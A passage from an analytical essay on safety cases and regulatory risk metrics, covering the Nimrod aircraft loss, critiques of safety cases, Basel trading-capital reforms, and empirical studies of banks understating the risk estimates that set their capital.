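| Any fuel that enters will not ignite | Insulation keeps surfaces cool enough | Inspection of the insulation |
| A fire would not destroy the aircraft | The crew could detect and extinguish it | Tests of the detectors and extinguishers |

The main advantage of a written argument over a pile of test results is that a sceptical reader can see which claims matter and challenge the weak ones. But a written argument doesn't guarantee that anyone will check its claims against the actual system.

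### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and run into a compartment beside a fuel tank, where a hot-air duct ignited it. The danger came from modifications that manufacturers had made between about 1969 and 1989.

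Regulations of September 2002 required military aircraft to have a safety case, and work on the Nimrod's had already begun. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that the Nimrod safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

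The Military Aviation Authority lists several entries in the safety case that did not match the aircraft:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct operated only when the engines started | It operated routinely in flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation lowered the temperature of the duct's surface | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some parts |
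| A leak from a fuel coupling would occur once in a million flying hours | The RAF recorded 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

Fuel overflow during refuelling was not listed as a danger to this compartment, although crews had seen fuel escape from the valve in front of it and run back along the fuselage. Maintenance staff or aircrew could have corrected most of these entries, but nobody involved them.

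BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the possible duct fire was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not disclose how much work was unfinished. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the work was still under way, but nobody drew the right lesson from it.

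Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people who produced the safety case believed they were only documenting what they already knew. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". He recalled that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. A former railway inspector told Cullen's inquiry that auditors had followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Power had described much the same habit in teaching and medicine.

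It is less clear how much harm the false assurance itself did. The safety case cannot have made the Nimrod's crews complacent, since very few people at their base knew it existed, and BAE Systems had the only terminal with full access to it. It did reassure the project team, whose job was to deal with the hazards. But that team already thought the aircraft was safe, and might have overlooked the duct even without a safety case. BAE Systems also kept quiet about unfinished work, which is closer to underreporting than to people misreading an honestly reported number.

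Haddon-Cave's firmest conclusion was that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He therefore recommended that the armed forces keep safety cases but make them shorter, write them in-house with the help of aircrew and maintenance staff, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would take safety for granted. Although the name did not catch on, the requirement survived, and the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205* now covers every aircraft on the UK military register.

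### Should engineers argue that a system is safe?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that better writing and wider consultation would not fix the main problem. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, she argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and discount the rest. Engineers who have to show that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons to think so. Leveson would instead ask them to find out how the aircraft could kill someone. She also complained that supporters of safety cases had published a great deal about how to write them but very little evidence that they prevent accidents.

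Leveson pointed to SUBSAFE as a better model, a programme that the US Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. SUBSAFE requires objective evidence, such as inspection records, that critical parts and work meet its standards, and the Navy has not lost a submarine certified under it. But this record comes from one organisation with strict discipline and generous funding, so it cannot show how much of the success comes from avoiding safety-case arguments.

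Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York who helped develop the diagrams that many safety cases use, had already listed several of these dangers in 2008. One was the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is final, when they can only make excuses for its faults. Another was the lack of people skilled enough to challenge a safety case. Kelly considered these failures of practice. He and his York colleague John McDermid also wanted authors to claim only that they had controlled the risks, and to state where more work was needed. That wording makes it easier to admit a problem, though an author can still be biased about whether the controls work.

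Later defenders accepted more of Leveson's criticism. In 2020, the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed that authors search for "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, and record how they resolved each one. For the claim that the crew could put out a fire in the Nimrod's compartment, an obvious defeater is that the compartment might have no extinguisher, which an engineer could have checked by looking.

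The method still needs someone independent and patient enough to look for defeaters and take them seriously, which was QinetiQ's job on the Nimrod.

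## The case for required metrics, and for repairing them

Defenders of required metrics accept that the numbers are often wrong, but argue that a wrong number is easier to find and correct than a wrong impression. The errors in the Nimrod safety case, for example, came to light because its assumptions were written down. Anyone can compare its estimate of fuel leaks with the RAF's records. An experienced officer's opinion that the aircraft was sound would have given the inquiry much less to check.

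### Why require an estimate at all

A rule that requires one risk figure for the whole firm makes someone add up every department's exposures. Some banks had not done this properly before the 2008 crisis. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, on senior managers who knew about the subprime mortgages on their banks' own books but not about their further exposure through off-balance-sheet vehicles, trading partners and complex securities. The example also counts against the defenders of required metrics, because large banks already had to calculate VaR, and a required total helps only if it covers the places where the risk is.

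Defenders can also argue that the alternative, expert judgment, is often less accurate. In 2000, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people's health and behaviour with those of a fixed formula. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the studies. But researchers could check those predictions against many outcomes. The result is weaker evidence about losses that happen once in a thousand days, because there are few past cases to inform either formulas or experts.

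Compulsory statements can be informative too. In *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance*, Baugh, Ege and Yust studied banks from 2005 to 2017 and found that those disclosing a material weakness in their controls later took more risk and were more likely to suffer large losses. Investors could therefore have learned about a bank's risk from the disclosure, whether or not the duty to disclose improved banks' controls.

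Some defenders add that banks will stop taking the number seriously unless it has consequences. *Reining in capital models is bad for risk management*, a 2015 editorial on the trade news site Risk.net, predicted that if regulators ignored models' results when setting capital but asked banks to keep modelling for their own benefit, banks would answer, "Why bother?" Models are expensive to build and defend, and a lower capital charge helps to pay for them. But the prospect of a lower charge also gives banks a reason to make their risk estimates too low.

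### Do stronger risk managers make safer banks?

Ellul and Yerramilli's study is often cited in support of formal risk management. They examined 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. From company filings for 1994 to 2009, they built an index of how much power each bank gave its risk managers. It combined six items:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
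- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people at the bank
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. When they compared each bank with itself in other years from 1995 to 2010, the figure was about 13%. However, once they allowed fully for the banks' size, those with stronger risk managers did not hold significantly fewer of the riskier mortgage securities.

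The study provides little direct evidence about mandated metrics. The index contains no risk figure, and the study compares banks under broadly the same national rules, so it cannot show what those rules achieved. At most, it suggests that a risk figure does more good where someone has the authority to act on it.

Even that is uncertain, because a cautious bank might choose both a powerful risk officer and safe assets. Further tests suggested that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not fully explain the result. But banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian crisis later had weaker risk management and did not strengthen it more than other banks, which suggests a lasting difference in culture. Dey and Smith (2016), in *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk*, likewise found lower scores on a similar index at banks with materialistic chief executives.

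The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later allowed a more direct test. Under the Act, US regulators required larger banks to have a risk committee, and the largest to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared 14 banks that had to create a committee with 38 that already had one. Risk fell in both groups, and the new committees made no detectable difference. Banks that had to appoint a risk officer became riskier relative to the others, but there were only four of them. Results from banks that chose to give their risk managers power may therefore not apply to banks that appoint them because the law requires it.

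### Measuring more of the risk

Reformers agree with many criticisms of VaR but blame the design of the rules. In 2019, the Basel Committee completed its main reform for trading, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). The FRTB replaces 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days.

For an ordinary portfolio, this changes little. Book A, the earlier example with normally distributed results and a VaR of $10m, has a 97.5% expected shortfall of about $10.05m. Book B, which sold crash insurance, had a VaR that showed no loss at all. Crash days make up a fifth of its worst 2.5% of days, so its new figure is:

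(0.2 × $500m) − (0.8 × $3m) ≈ $98m

The new rules also require banks to estimate losses for a period of market stress, and to assume that selling a position could take 10 to 120 days, depending on the asset. A trader can still get around the measure by making a loss larger and rarer, as Armstrong and Brigo showed. Expected shortfall is also harder to backtest, because only about six days a year fall in the worst 2.5%, and an average of six losses is a noisy guide to whether a model is right. The FRTB therefore still tests models by counting the days on which losses exceed VaR, although VaR is no longer used to set the capital charge.

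Another repair deals with prices that a model cannot estimate reliably. For each risk factor, such as the price of a particular company's debt, a bank must find 100 real transactions or firm quotes in a year, or 24 if every 90-day period has at least four. If a factor fails this test, the bank must take it out of its main model and hold separate capital against a severe loss, with little allowance for diversification.

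This responds directly to risk displacement, because exposures that the model leaves out now carry their own charge. But it works only for gaps the bank can identify, and it makes thinly traded assets more expensive to hold even when they are not especially risky.

The FRTB also checks whether each trading desk's model explains the desk's actual profits and losses. Another Risk.net editorial, *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB*, points out that this test can be harder to pass for a desk that hedges its risks than for one that takes large bets.

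Suppose two desks have models that are each typically off by $0.5m a day. One desk's results typically vary by $10m a day, so its model tracks them almost perfectly. The other desk is well hedged, and its results vary by only $0.5m. If the errors are random and normally distributed, the rank correlation between its model and its results is about 0.69. The rules disqualify a desk below 0.70, so the safer desk would lose permission to use its model and the riskier one would keep it.

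### Limiting what a model can save

Other reforms leave the models unchanged but limit how much capital a bank can save by using them. The output floor requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard tables would give. If a bank's models produce €40bn and the tables produce €80bn, the bank must use €58bn, which raises its minimum capital from €3.2bn to about €4.6bn. Once a bank reaches the floor, it gains nothing from lower estimates, but a bank well above the floor still benefits from them.

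The capital floor replaces some of the errors in banks' own risk models with errors in the regulator's standard tables. A bank whose capital requirement is set by the floor therefore has a reason to look for assets whose risk the tables understate.

The leverage ratio does not use risk weights. It divides a bank's tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, by its total exposures, and the international minimum is 3%. For a bank with €1tn of assets and an average risk weight of 25%, the basic risk-based rule requires tier 1 capital of 6% of risk-weighted assets, or €15bn, while the leverage ratio requires €30bn. Understating the probability of default would not lower this bank's requirement, because the leverage ratio does not take that probability into account. But a risky loan needs no more capital than a safe one, which gives the bank a reason to choose the risky loan.

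Reformers therefore want banks to meet both the leverage ratio and the risk-based capital requirement. A bank that understates its risk weights comes closer to breaching the leverage ratio as it grows, and one that switches to riskier assets needs more capital under the risk-based requirement.

### Inspecting the models

A supervisor can also examine the models themselves. The European Central Bank (ECB) did this between 2016 and 2021 in its targeted review of internal models. Its teams carried out 200 investigations at 65 large banks and recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings. The ECB could require a bank to hold extra capital until it corrected any serious ones. The review raised the risk-weighted assets calculated with the investigated models by about €275bn, or 12%.

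Both sides can cite this result. Models that supervisors had already approved produced capital requirements well below what the ECB thought right. But outsiders could find the problems and act on them, which they could not have done if the banks had relied on undocumented judgement. The increase alone does not show that banks had deliberately understated risk, since the ECB was also imposing a common reading of rules that national supervisors had interpreted differently.

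### Penalties that hardly deter

Inspections on this scale are rare, so backtesting is the main check on a trading model between them. Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, asked whether the penalties for too many exceptions are strong enough to make banks report truthfully. In her theoretical model, a bank weighs a lower capital charge now against a possible penalty later, and the more it fears uncertainty, the smaller the penalty needed to make it report truthfully. She then studied 19 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2016.

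The penalties were small. On average, they added 0.09 to the multiplier of 3, which cost a bank at least $13m. Seven of the 19 banks never paid one. The banks reported 98 changes to their models, of which 53 lowered required capital and 30 raised it. One of Sizova's estimates is that a bank with ten exceptions in the past year was only about two percentage points more likely to change its model in a given quarter than a bank with none. Another method gave a larger effect.

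The penalty table in the 1996 rules helps to explain this. The model in the earlier example covers only 97% of days and so understates VaR by about 19%. Its multiplier, averaged over the number of exceptions it might have in a year, would be about 3.63, compared with 3.05 for an accurate model. Its capital charge would still be about 4% lower than the accurate model's. The stronger deterrent is the 22% chance that the model lands in the red zone, where the bank might lose permission to use it.

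Sizova also found that, after allowing for market volatility, banks had nearly three times as many exceptions in the quarter they switched to stricter models as banks that made no change. She takes this as a sign that the new models were no better, but some of those exceptions may have come before the switch, or even caused it. Exceptions are also an imperfect sign of underreporting. From 2002 to 2006, the banks averaged 0.09 a quarter, far below the 0.63 that accurate models would produce, so they were overstating VaR in calm years. From 2007 to 2010, they averaged 1.05, which is above it.

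Sizova warns that the latest reforms could make truthful reporting less likely, because they halve the largest penalty from 1 to 0.5 while increasing the capital that banks can save by understating risk. But the FRTB also halves the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so ten exceptions still raise the charge by only a third, as they did before.

### Simple rules and blunt ones

Every repair so far except the leverage ratio makes the rules longer or depends on more inspection. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued instead for simpler rules in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 speech he wrote with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without solving equations of motion, by running so its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane thought regulators needed similarly simple rules because they know too little about rare crises to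 estimate the thousands of quantities in a large bank's models. A formula with many parameters can fit the past closely and still predict the future badly. Complicated rules also give banks more ways to hide risk.

Haldane and Madouros compared about 100 large banks at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio helped to distinguish those that later failed from those that survived, while the risk-weighted ratio did not, which suggests that a more detailed metric is not always more accurate. But few countries outside North America required a leverage ratio at the time, so most of these banks had little reason to manipulate it. The ratio might predict failure less well once every bank has to meet it, as Goodhart's law implies.

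Critics usually reply that a simple rule is blunt. A leverage ratio treats all assets alike, so it can discourage low-risk business such as trading government bonds. US regulators gave this reason when they loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banks in November 2025, according to Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026).

Regulators can choose how steeply risk weights rise with estimated risk, so their options go beyond a single flat ratio or a detailed model. Jager and Schulz (2025), in *Nonlinear Bank Capital Regulation*, tried to work out how steep the rise should be. They used German records in which several banks lent to the same company but estimated different probabilities of default. Because the company was the same, differences in lending could reveal how banks respond to risk weights.

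They applied their estimates to a 2023 US proposal that would have replaced banks' own credit models with two main weights, 65% for low-risk loans and 100% for high-risk loans. For the €100m loan with a risk weight of 35%, required capital would rise from €2.8m to €5.2m. The simulated effects were large:

| Outcome | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Lending to low-risk borrowers | Down, by roughly 20–40% |
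| Lending to high-risk borrowers | Up, by roughly 20–40% |
| Total lending | Down 3.6% |
| Banks' equity | Up 4.3% |
| Probability of a bailout | Down 1.4 percentage points |

The flatter weights therefore moved lending towards riskier companies, as critics of blunt rules would expect. But banks also held more equity, which made them safer overall. Jager and Schulz conclude that the proposed weights were close to the best available. Households gained because bailouts became less likely, while banks lost, as did business owners on average.

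Their main analysis assumes that banks report the probability of default honestly, so it leaves out one possible benefit of flat weights, which is that banks gain less by understating default risk. The results also come from simulations based largely on German lending, and US regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal before anyone could see its effects.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Many of the repairs are still not fully in force.

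| Repair | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall for trading | Due in January 2027 | Planned for January 2028 for banks using models | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Output floor | In force since 2025, rising to 72.5% by 2030 | Due in January 2027, rising to 72.5% by 2030 | Largest banks must meet the stricter of a modelled and a standard requirement; the proposal would end this double calculation |
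| Leverage ratio | 3% minimum | 3.25% minimum, leaving out deposits at the central bank | 3% for large banks, with a smaller extra buffer for the very largest since 2026 |

In all three places, VaR therefore still sets trading capital for banks that use internal models, more than a decade after the Basel Committee decided to replace it. Competition between financial centres is one reason. The European Commission twice postponed its trading rules because other large economies had not adopted theirs. The second postponement, in June 2025, moved the start date to January 2027. In June 2026 the Commission kept that date but added a multiplier that, according to the bank lobby group AFME (2026), cancels any resulting increase in market-risk capital until the end of 2029. European banks would still have to calculate the new measure during those three years. The Commission is already preparing permanent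 changes, and *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in December that the Commission would probably drop a planned discount for the standard method.

The US proposal would abolish banks' own credit models and give each bank a single capital calculation. The law firm Holland & Knight reports in *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* that the whole package would cut the largest banks' required core capital by up to about 4.8%. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

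Meanwhile, many banks are giving up on trading models. The Risk.net editorial on the FRTB reported that European banks preparing for the new rules expected to cut their use of models drastically, because the models were certain to cost money but might not save capital. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) found that the EU's temporary relief has done little to change this. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that risk managers expect only a small revival even if Europe copies the American changes. If they are right, banks will use expected shortfall to calculate capital for only a minority of trading desks, and the regulators' standard formulas for the rest.

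## Do banks understate the risks that set their capital?

Output floors, inspections and penalties are meant to address the suspicion that banks understate their risks. Several studies have found evidence of this in lending and trading, and some of it is hard to explain as honest error.

### Two banks, one borrower

The most convincing test comes from Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied 1,603 German banks, of which 45, mostly large, applied to set their capital using their own estimates of the probability of default. Each of these 45 banks divided its lending into portfolios, such as loans to small companies, and supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over up to five years.

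Until a portfolio was approved, the standard rules set its capital requirement, but the bank still had to report a probability of default for each borrower. The same bank therefore made some estimates that affected its capital requirement and others that did not.

Many companies borrowed from two of these banks at once. Suppose a toolmaker has one loan from a bank whose portfolio has been approved and another from a bank whose portfolio has not yet been approved. Both banks have to estimate the chance that the toolmaker will default within a year. Differences in collateral should not affect their estimates, because the capital formula deals with collateral separately.

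Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates of default probability for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where those estimates set the bank's capital. The gap remained after they allowed for differences between banks in each year, so differences in banks' optimism do not fully explain it. At the median estimate of 0.38%, correcting an error of this size would raise the capital required for an unsecured €100m loan from about €5.2m to between €5.9m and €6.1m.

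The averages for all company loans at the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012 point the same way:

| | Estimate set capital | Estimate did not set capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share of loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans with lower risk estimates defaulted more often. Poor models probably don't explain this, because banks began with the portfolios for which they had the most data, and the approved models were slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default. The approved models ranked borrowers well but underestimated the overall level of risk.

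### How large was the shortfall?

Behn and colleagues also calculated how much capital the approved loans would have needed if the banks had used actual default rates in the formula. The requirement for the unsecured part of these loans would have risen by €34.7bn, or 76%. Most of the increase came from the loans that banks considered safest, because the formula is steepest where the probability of default is low:

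| Reported probability of default | Capital for an unsecured €100m loan, from reported estimates | From actual default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.9m | €6.1m |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.9m | €7.8m |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.7m | €9.4m |
| Above 1.1% | €13.5m | €14.3m |

In the lowest group, banks put the average probability of default at 0.06%, and 0.53% of the loans defaulted.

Banks' incentives may explain only part of the 76% figure, which measures how far capital fell short of what the defaults of those years called for. The shortfall also includes any errors the banks would have made anyway. Sorting loans by their estimates also gathers loans whose estimates were too low by chance into the lowest group, just as Maymin and Maymin's least volatile shares were partly those whose volatility was underestimated by chance. The comparison of two banks lending to the same firm avoids both problems.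 It implies that correcting the bias would raise required capital by 12.5% to 17.5% for the median loan, and by more for safer ones. The ECB's later inspections, which raised risk-weighted assets by 12%, suggest an error of similar size.

### Why the bias appeared in new loans

When the German banks moved a portfolio to the new rules, their risk estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly. The banks did not cut the estimates as soon as they began to set their capital, a crude form of cheating that supervisors could easily have noticed.

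The bias appeared in new lending instead. Within approved portfolios, Behn and colleagues compared loans granted in the year after the reform with loans granted in the year before. Banks underestimated default rates on the newer loans by 0.8 percentage points more than on the older ones in 2009, and by about 1 point more in 2010. Portfolios still under the standard rules showed no such difference between newer and older loans, so a general decline in lending standards during 2007 cannot easily explain the result.

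The data do not show how the new estimates became too low. Banks may have left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as a loan officer's knowledge that a company's managers are weak. Leaving this out lowers the estimate without any change to the approved model.

Recorded risk estimates could also be too low without any dishonesty. Suppose that a company's true probability of default is 0.4%, and that three banks estimate it at 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the business. The three estimates are right on average, but the official records then contain only the 0.2%. Economists call this the winner's curse. This explanation is consistent with the fact that banks using their own models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and did so most for borrowers with low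 estimates.

Interest rates are evidence against this innocent explanation. A bank that won a customer because it was sincerely optimistic should have charged less than its rivals. Instead, banks charged higher rates on loans in approved portfolios, even to the same firm in the same year, which suggests that they were charging for risk they did not report.

This is the closest the study comes to showing what the banks knew, but it has weaknesses. The loan register contains no interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from loan balances and companies' accounts, for only about 12,000 of nearly 300,000 yearly loan records. A higher rate can also reflect a bank's costs or bargaining power. And a bank can change its rates at any time, whereas frequent departures from an approved model attract questions from the supervisor, so the rates might have reflected new information that the models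 were too rigid to include.

The link between the estimates and banks' incentives is harder to explain away. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same firm in the same year than banks with more. The best-capitalised banks' estimates were higher than the actual default rates on their loans. The largest banks understated risk less, which fits the pattern less well. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they point out that capital was too low whether or not the banks knew they were understating risk.

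### Trading losses at banks short of capital

A VaR figure is easier to check than a probability of default, because trading results arrive every day. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts exceptions (days with losses above VaR) in 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks. An accurate 99% model should average about 0.63 exceptions a quarter.

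| Period | Average exceptions per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

This pattern could appear even if banks reported their risk honestly. Their models estimate risk from past prices, so the estimates will be too low when markets suddenly become volatile and too high after markets calm down. Begley and colleagues therefore asked which banks had the exceptions. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, so an accurate model will have an exception on one day in a hundred however risky the bank is. If exceptions become more common when a bank is short of capital, its VaR has become too low.

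The researchers compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. That is a very large fall, equivalent to going from 5% to about 3%. By the researchers' rough estimate, a bank in that position understates its VaR by about 20%. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses. It was also almost twice as strong after a bank's share price fell by at least 5% in a quarter, when raising new capital is especially difficult.

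Some banks may simply have had models that performed badly in the financial crisis. Those banks would have lost capital and had more exceptions even if they reported honestly. The result held when Begley and colleagues left out 2007, when they controlled for each bank's earlier exceptions, and when they controlled for the types of asset it traded. But when they left out the whole crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the full comparison no longer showed a statistically detectable effect, so the finding depends heavily on that period.

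### The step from green to yellow

Begley and colleagues used a step in the backtesting penalties to separate the effects of incentives from those of bad models. A bank's fifth exception in a year moves it from the green zone to the yellow, which adds 0.40 to its capital multiplier and can require it to defend its model. Each of the next five exceptions adds only 0.10 to 0.15.

A bank near the top of the green zone therefore has a strong reason to keep its VaR high enough to avoid another exception. A bank in the yellow zone has already incurred most of the penalty, so it has less to lose by reporting a low VaR. Begley and colleagues assumed that the quality of banks' models does not change suddenly at the boundary between the two zones.

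Begley and colleagues sorted banks by their exceptions in the previous three quarters and assumed that an honest bank would have about one more in the next. Banks with two or three exceptions, which could expect to finish the year in the green zone, averaged 0.50 in the following quarter. Banks with four to seven, which could expect to finish in the yellow zone, averaged 2.48. Begley and colleagues found no meaningful effect when they moved the dividing line to other numbers of exceptions.

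The jump is striking, but the yellow group contains only 24 observations, even when it includes banks that had eight exceptions. Exceptions also tend to cluster in turbulent markets, and a bank with six recent exceptions may well have a worse model than a bank with two.

### Which modelling choices lower reported risk

If banks do report low VaR figures on purpose, they may do so through choices that the rules leave to them. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova looked for three such choices in the published reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019.

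A bank must choose how to simulate changes in market prices. In historical simulation, it applies past price changes to its current portfolio. In Monte Carlo simulation, it uses a statistical model to generate a wider range of random scenarios. The bank must also choose how to obtain the ten-day VaR that sets its capital. It can calculate it directly or multiply a one-day VaR by the square root of ten, so a one-day VaR of €10m becomes a ten-day VaR of about €32m. It also chooses how much past data to use, with a required minimum of one year.

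| Option with higher reported VaR | Alternative | Difference in VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | Mostly historical simulation | At least 10% |
| Scaling up a one-day figure | Calculating ten-day VaR directly | At least 13% |
| More than one year of data | The one-year minimum | About 50% |

Banks with less equity were on average about 30% less likely to choose the options with higher VaR. None of the choices meaningfully changed a bank's chance of a penalty.

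Much of this evidence compares different banks, because few banks changed their simulation method and only one changed the length of its data. Other differences between the banks could therefore explain part of the gaps. For example, a bank might use historical simulation because its trading is simple. But *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026, accepted version) reports that banks with the less strict simulation method had higher actual market risk, which makes that explanation less plausible.

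The cautious option is also not always clear. Using a longer data period raised VaR on average, but banks that did so had about 38% more exceptions. Most of this difference came from the crisis, when data from the calm years before it made their models slower to react. A bank that chose a short data period in 2006 could have been trying to lower its capital requirement or to build a model that responded quickly to new conditions.

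Supervisors appear to limit banks' choice of risk model. Mariathasan and colleagues identified 252 model changes that supervisors had approved. Banks with less equity were less likely to move to a stricter model, but no more likely to move to a looser one. Supervisors may have rejected some of these banks' requests, but the data include only approved changes. In countries with more supervisors per bank, strong and weak banks chose more similar models.

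### Saving capital on loans to pay for trading

A bank with a risky trading book can also reduce the capital it must hold against its other assets. *A comprehensive view on risk reporting* (Abbassi and Schmidt, 2018) tests for this in the German loan records, again by comparing different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower at the same time. The sample covers 38 banks and 17,339 borrowers from 2008 to 2012.

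Abbassi and Schmidt found that banks with more market risk reported less risk on their loans. When market risk was one standard deviation higher, the reported probability of default was 0.03 percentage points lower, which reduced the risk weight by about 3.6 points. On a €100m loan, this lowers the capital requirement by roughly €0.3m. The effect was strongest at banks with the least capital, and they could not detect it at banks with the most.

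A bank's trading positions have no obvious bearing on whether a toolmaker will repay its loan, so an honest mistake about the toolmaker should not depend on them. This makes the result unusually good evidence that banks deliberately understate risk, even though the amounts are small. It is not fully independent of the findings by Behn and colleagues, because both studies used the same loan register and the same years.

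Abbassi and Schmidt themselves regard the behaviour as discretion the rules allowed. They found it only at banks using the advanced version of the internal ratings-based approach, in which a bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default. In the simpler version, a bank can adjust only the probability of default, so banks that wanted to manipulate their figures should have lowered it there too.

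The effect also faded, and from 2013 to 2016 it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Supervision had become stricter by then, but the crisis had also passed, and banks may have had less need to save capital.

### The case for the banks

Banks' VaR figures were usually too high before the crisis, as the low number of exceptions shows, although a bank trying to save capital would want them to be low. Begley and colleagues also cite a 2002 study by Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien, which found cautious VaR figures at six large American banks from 1998 to 2000.

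Banks that overstate their risk in good years may still understate it strategically in bad ones. When a bank has capital to spare, it can easily meet the higher requirement that comes with a high VaR, and the high VaR protects it from the expensive fifth exception. Begley and colleagues suggest that this may be why the early figures were so cautious. When capital runs short, the bank can benefit more from reporting a low VaR. But ordinary prudence, or models that still included data from an earlier period of turbulence, would also explain the caution in the early, calm years.

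The banking industry's defence is Europe Economics' *The Uses (and Abuses) of Modelling Adjustments* (2016), a review that the lobby group AFME commissioned. It examined how much model updates changed banks' risk-weighted assets for credit risk. The main data covered 40 European banks in 2014 and 16 in 2013, with a further series for 11 of the largest. If banks were manipulating their models, updates should have reduced risk-weighted assets most at banks with little spare capital, low profits or expensive funding.

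Europe Economics found no such relationship. At Barclays, for example, model updates in 2014 increased risk-weighted assets by £11.9bn. The consultancy called its result "wholly inconsistent with the hypothesis that this is common practice".

That conclusion is too strong. The analysis included so few banks that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also covered only changes to models, whereas the German bias arose in new loans that banks assessed with existing models. The statements that Europe Economics used classify new lending as a change in the size of a bank's assets, not as a model update.

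Europe Economics also cites a Basel Committee estimate that about 75% of the variation in credit risk weights reflects real differences in risk. For example, a bank that lends mostly against homes should have lower risk weights than one that lends to small companies. Some of the remaining quarter comes from national rules and honest disagreement, so manipulation can explain only a small part of the differences in risk weights between banks.

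But comparing banks with each other does not reveal a bias they all share. If every bank's risk weights were a fifth too low, the weights would still differ in the same proportions, and every bank would have too little capital. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the risk figures banks submitted to the European Banking Authority's 2024 comparison of market-risk models varied less than the year before, partly because the banks supplied better data. This closer agreement is limited reassurance, because the figures could still all be too low.

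### Between lying and honest error

Banks more likely chose the more convenient of several defensible figures than simply made errors or deliberately falsified their estimates. Error alone poorly explains why estimates depend on whether they set capital, or on how much risk a bank has in its trading book. Deliberate falsification does not fit well either, since the German banks left their existing estimates alone and the approved models had passed inspection.

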